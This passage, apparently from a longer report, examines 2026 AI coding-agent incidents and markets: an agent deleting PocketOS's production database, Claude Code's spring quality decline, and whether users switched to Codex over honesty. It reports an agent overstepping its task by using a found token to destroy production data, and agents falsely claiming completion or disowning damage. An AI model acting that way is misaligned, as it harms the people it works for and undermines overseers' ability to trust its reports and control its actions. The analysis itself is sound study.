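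When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had acted without being asked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot itself. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

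The admission did little to calm Crane. He published it under the heading "It Confessed in Writing", used it as evidence against Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers. His customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, and knowing the true cause did not restore those records. For users in his position, honesty after the event is worth much less than an agent that stays within its task. His reaction also gives companies an incentive to prefer vague admissions from their agents, because frank ones are more useful to an angry customer posting in public.

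Railway restored the data on the Sunday after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway then changed its system so that deletions requested by software take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made through its website do. It added a similar delay for backups and promised to make each token's permissions clearer. All of these measures limit what an agent can destroy, regardless of what it reports.

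Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Neither ABC News nor Railway reports whether he replaced Cursor, restricted its permissions or moved to another host, although Railway said it was working with him on improvements. His original post had urged readers to check what their tokens could do and to keep backups elsewhere. At least one Railway customer describes adding a separate backup system after reading it, in a forum thread begun by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

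## Changing products: Claude Code, Codex and what buyers say decides

Lemkin and Crane each lost a database and kept using AI. In March and April 2026, a much larger group of customers had reason to leave Claude Code, because its work got worse for weeks and Codex was a close substitute. Some users cancelled and explained why in public. Their explanations are stated preferences, while user numbers, revenue and companies' payments show what customers did.

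### What went wrong with Claude Code

On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The models had not changed, and the API for other software worked normally throughout.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Faster but less intelligent work |
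| Bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of action |
| Limit of 25 words between actions and 100 words in final responses | April 16 | April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise it with one command, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most left it at medium. Others wanted better work even if it took longer, and they complained until Anthropic restored the old default. Those who left it at medium may have preferred speed, or may just not have bothered to change the setting.

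The bug affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. In a blog post, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open. Heavy users like him were the most exposed to the bug.

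The third change bears directly on honest reporting because it shortened the agent's work reports. A hundred words leave little room to list what failed or went unchecked, although the instruction allowed more when a task required it. The bug could also have made reports less accurate, since an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning can only guess why it made an edit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who blamed the instructions to be brief for making the agent skip written checks that would have exposed its mistakes. Anthropic's review covers the quality of the work but gives no figures on the accuracy of the reports.

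Estimates of how far quality fell vary widely. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claude wrote the analysis from her team's logs. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she found that the agent had shifted from reading files before acting to editing first, and concluded that it could not be trusted with complex engineering.

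Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites a security firm's chief executive whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and OpenAI's models in around 30%. But two older Claude models had introduced one in 50% and 51% of tasks, so those tests show a lasting gap with OpenAI and hardly any decline.

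### The reasons people gave for leaving

Nolan reports that several users said they had cancelled. Nobody has published a count, and Anthropic had not released subscriber numbers, so the evidence is what individuals wrote, much of it in places where angry users gather.

One of the largest discussions began on the forum Hacker News on April 6 and continued over the following days, under the title *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. The examples below come from that thread, Nolan's article and a subscriber's blog post, rogs.me's *Anthropic is pushing away its paying customers* (2026). Not everyone in these examples had cancelled, but all were leaving, looking at alternatives or finding it harder to stay.

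| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreliable work | Quality varied so much that the user had to review everything closely |
| False claims by the agent | The agent broke things and then said the damage had nothing to do with it |
| Usage limits | The agent used up the allowance before finishing a plan, leaving a six-hour wait |
| Price | A $20 Codex plan seemed better value than Claude's Max plan |
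| The company's conduct | Anthropic banned outside tools with less than a day's notice, or made users feel "gaslit" |

Many people gave more than one reason. *User Cancels Claude Code Subscription Over Token Issues* summarizes a widely discussed cancellation post that complained of token problems, declining quality and poor customer support. Two complaints could also have the same cause. Anthropic believes the bug that discarded reasoning also made people's usage limits run out faster, because the agent had to reprocess more text on each turn.

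The commenter who objected to the agent's denials is the clearest case of someone put off by its conduct more than by its code. This person had subscribed since December 2024 and had "learned and accepted that Claude produces bad code". They were most frustrated that the agent ignored instructions, fixed things nobody had asked it to fix and disowned the damage, and they were now looking for alternatives. Two of these complaints concern scope and one concerns a false report. The commenter also questioned whether the more expensive models are worth their price, so honesty was not the only consideration.

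Another commenter, who expected to cancel, argued that an inconsistent model is worse than a bad one. They couldn't tell how far to trust the output, so they had to review even simple work intensively, which was exhausting. An agent that flagged its own doubtful results would have saved them some of the reviewing, but the commenter was complaining about uneven work and didn't mention the agent's reports.

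AMD's case is similar. Laurenzo's analysis listed Claude claiming completion against instructions as one of its behaviors, so her team had noticed false claims. But she wrote that the team had moved to another supplier because the new supplier's work was better, according to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, which cites The Register.

Usage limits drew at least as much attention as quality. Quimby reports in *Claude Code Quota Limits Are Breaking Workflows* that on April 12 two of the top three stories on Hacker News were about Claude Code's quotas. In one, subscribers described using up a week's allowance in an afternoon. A subscriber who paid $100 a month wrote on rogs.me that Claude was "without question" the best model for programming, but he objected to losing the use of outside tools overnight, a problem that neither a more capable nor a more honest agent would have fixed.

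Some users in the Hacker News thread hadn't noticed any decline. Several of them gave the agent small, well-specified tasks and reviewed each step. That may have protected them from the worst of the changes, and it made them less dependent on the agent's reports.

### False reports by an agent and misleading statements by a company

Much of the anger that spring was about Anthropic's own honesty. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives later said they had made some of the changes to speed up the product and in response to feedback. One user wrote on X that Anthropic had "gaslit users and pretended nothing was wrong".

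Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency, and the record is mixed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in the Hacker News thread that the product had notified users of the lower effort setting and let them opt out. That change was not secret, then, although some commenters called it silent. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause of the bug and could not have explained it before then. But the review came about seven weeks after the first change, according to LeadDev. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most value notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

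These complaints would have been just as justified if every work report from Claude Code had been accurate, so counting them as demand for honest agents would exaggerate that demand. Anthropic promised wider testing of changes to its instructions, gradual releases and a new X account to explain product decisions, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. None of these remedies involved comparing agents' reports with their logs, as a fix for a dishonest agent would.

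The two kinds of dishonesty can harm a developer in a similar way, though. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer who criticized Anthropic's response, described people being made to question the quality of their own work when the product was at fault. A false "fixed and tested" has the same effect on a smaller scale, because the user may look for the fault in the prompt or in code the agent never touched. People who resent one would probably resent the other if they found out. But a false work report usually has one reader, whereas thousands of users could compare notes about Claude Code's decline.

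One commenter wished Anthropic sold a plan at five times the price with a promise not to make the product worse two weeks later, and wrote, "It's worth it for my business, I'd pay it." This is one person's hypothetical offer, and it was for steady service, which may or may not include accurate reports.

### Claude Code and Codex in the totals

Claude Code had a similar problem the year before. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed complaints from August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Some developers moved to Codex during those weeks. But OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and Anthropic had introduced weekly usage limits at the end of August, so users had at least three reasons to consider moving.

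More figures are available for 2026, but they measure different things for the two products. The revenue estimates for Claude Code come from *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which does not give their source. The Codex figures come from statements by OpenAI.

| 2026 | Claude Code, annualized revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | About $2.5 billion | Under 1 million |
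| End of March | Over $6 billion | Over 2 million |
| End of April | Over $10 billion | Over 4 million |
| June | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million |
| August | Not reported | 20 million, including ChatGPT Work |
| October | Not reported | Over 40 million, including ChatGPT Work |

Claude Code's revenue rose by about two-thirds in April, when complaints peaked. As at Replit, growth this fast can hide many cancellations. Suppose customers accounting for 4% of revenue normally leave each month, and that share doubled to 8%. On revenue of $6 billion, the extra loss would be $0.24 billion, against growth of $4 billion. Departures could therefore have increased greatly, although the figures rule out most customers leaving.

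Codex's growth fits the idea that some of those people moved to Codex. *Codex at Four Million* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that its weekly users rose from 2 million to 4 million in under two months. In the roughly five weeks after Anthropic's fixes, Codex added only about another million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). But OpenAI was also improving and promoting Codex then, and it released GPT-5.5 the same day Anthropic published its review. By June, about a fifth of Codex's users were knowledge workers rather than developers.

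The biggest surge in Codex users came in July, long after Anthropic had repaired Claude Code. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex passed 6 million users on July 12 and 8 million within days. OpenAI had also merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, suspended its five-hour usage limit and reset users' allowances as the count rose. The better model, easier access and looser limits arrived together, and any one of them would be reason enough to try a product.

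These later counts also combine Codex's users with those of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for research and documents. 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not explained what counts as active, or how many of the new users were ChatGPT customers who had merely triggered a new feature. The 40 million reported in 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) in October therefore doesn't show how many developers had switched coding agents.

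Claude Code's growth slowed that summer. 虎嗅网 cites figures from the data firm TickerTrends showing growth of 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for Codex. It attributes the slowdown to Claude Code having already won over most of the developers who were easy to convince. Three months had passed since the fixes, so the spring's complaints are an unlikely cause, unless they gave Claude Code a bad reputation that deterred new customers.

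Anthropic and OpenAI competed for these users on price and usage, which shows what they thought would win them over. In May, Anthropic moved subscribers' use of outside agent tools to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes angry replies from users, some of whom claimed to be switching to Codex, and an offer from OpenAI of two free months of Codex for new business customers. In July, 董 reports, Anthropic responded within hours to OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users by extending a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Both companies could change prices and limits overnight, but neither could have made its agent's reports more truthful that quickly.

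### Customers who keep both

Leaving a coding agent often means using it less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% of respondents used at least two agents. Someone who used Claude Code for most of their work in February and Codex for most of it in April might have kept both subscriptions. Neither company would then record a cancellation, and OpenAI would count that person as a new user.

People also divide work between agents by task. One commenter in the Hacker News thread used Claude Code for changes that could take 10 or 20 minutes, but often found they had waited for nothing. They would rather have Codex be wrong five times in ten minutes, because they could correct it after each minute. As in the invented example, honest reports save little time when checks are that quick, so users may want them mainly from the agent they leave to run alone.

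Companies do the same. Ramp, a corporate card and payment software provider, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. In *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), it reports that 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both.

### What companies' payments show

Ramp's records show that Anthropic gained customers throughout the months of the complaints. In January 2026, 19.5% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Anthropic's share then rose by more than six percentage points in March and 3.8 in April, when it overtook OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3%.

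In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, lists problems with Claude Code among the threats to Anthropic, including outages, rate limits and growing dissatisfaction with results. He also calls Codex "pretty good" and cheaper for the same tasks, and considers the cost of switching minimal. If he is right about switching, companies could easily have left Anthropic, but most evidently didn't want to.

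In January, 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves about 20% that paid only OpenAI and 3.5% that paid only Anthropic. If the 52% overlap applies to April, about 23% paid both, 10% only OpenAI and 12% only Anthropic. So while Claude Code was at its worst, the share paying only OpenAI would have fallen by half and the share paying only Anthropic would have more than tripled.

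This is good evidence that the episode didn't drive companies away from Anthropic, but it has gaps. As The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out, the index counts which companies pay a supplier, not how much they use or spend. A firm whose engineers had all moved to Codex would still count as an Anthropic customer if one marketing team kept its subscription. Firms that used Claude only through the API did not experience the decline. Developers who pay with their own cards, like many of the people in the Hacker News thread, are not in the data.

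Anthropic kept its lead for the rest of the year. It was ahead by 2.9 points in June, according to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and by 4.2 points in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Ramp's figures for both suppliers are much higher in June than in April, without an explanation, so the gap between them is safer to compare than the levels. Kharazian also found that spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1% in October and on Anthropic's by 0.5%, so OpenAI was gaining slightly by that measure.

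### How often companies switch, and why

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked technical leaders about switching models. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo concluded that performance mattered more than price, because customers moved to the best new models even when older ones got much cheaper. Menlo has a financial interest in both findings, since Anthropic sells expensive, high-performing models and benefits when customers stay.

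Ramp's data suggest a less settled market. About 4% of each supplier's business customers cancelled every month in early 2026. If that rate continued and nobody came back, 39% of a supplier's customers would leave within a year. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

Menlo and Ramp measured different things. Menlo asked people who build products on AI models, and replacing the model inside a product takes more work than cancelling a subscription. A cancellation in Ramp's records may be a small trial that ended. The companies Ramp counts as "switched" probably include some that still paid OpenAI, since about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI in the spring. Ramp also sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits if AI bills seem volatile. The figures suggest that companies readily add and drop subscriptions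 but seldom rebuild a product around a different supplier.

Ramp's payment data supports Menlo's finding that performance matters to buyers. In October 2026, the most capable model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% the month before, although cheaper models were available and average prices had fallen by 21% in a month. These models cost more per token, so their share of use is smaller. Still, the most commercially important buyers are paying extra for capability. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue from businesses, and engineering teams make up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

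None of these figures could show demand for honest reporting. Ramp records payments but not the reasons for them. Menlo's published results list performance and price as reasons for switching and give no figure for truthful reports. A manager who chose a supplier because its agents admit their failures would appear there, at best, as someone who cares about performance.

### Did honesty move anyone?

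One reading of the events of 2026 is that users switch products over reliability, and that honesty is part of reliability. Many of the complaints were about work that users could no longer depend on. At least one long-standing subscriber put up with bad code but not with an agent that denied responsibility for the damage it had done. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ explains that when quality drops in an automated process, the failure stays hidden until "3 tasks downstream", so accurate signals matter more as people supervise less. On this reading, people who complain of unreliability often mean that they have to check everything, and honest reports would spare them some of that checking.

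The other reading, that users follow capability, usage limits and price, explains more of the evidence. Codex grew fastest when OpenAI released a stronger model and relaxed its limits. Companies kept signing up with Anthropic while its agent was at its worst, and they spent most of their money on the most capable models. The departing users quoted here complained more often about each of quality, limits and cost than about false reports. They were also more specific about what they wanted instead, usually better work or more of it for the money.

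Honesty could still have influenced some users in ways these sources would miss, because users who catch a false claim along with broken work may complain only about the work. But the movement to Codex is poor evidence of whether honesty mattered. None of the people in these accounts who left for Codex said they were attracted by more truthful reports, and in April they had little way of knowing whether its reports were any better. Arena did not publish its first comparison of false completion claims until October.
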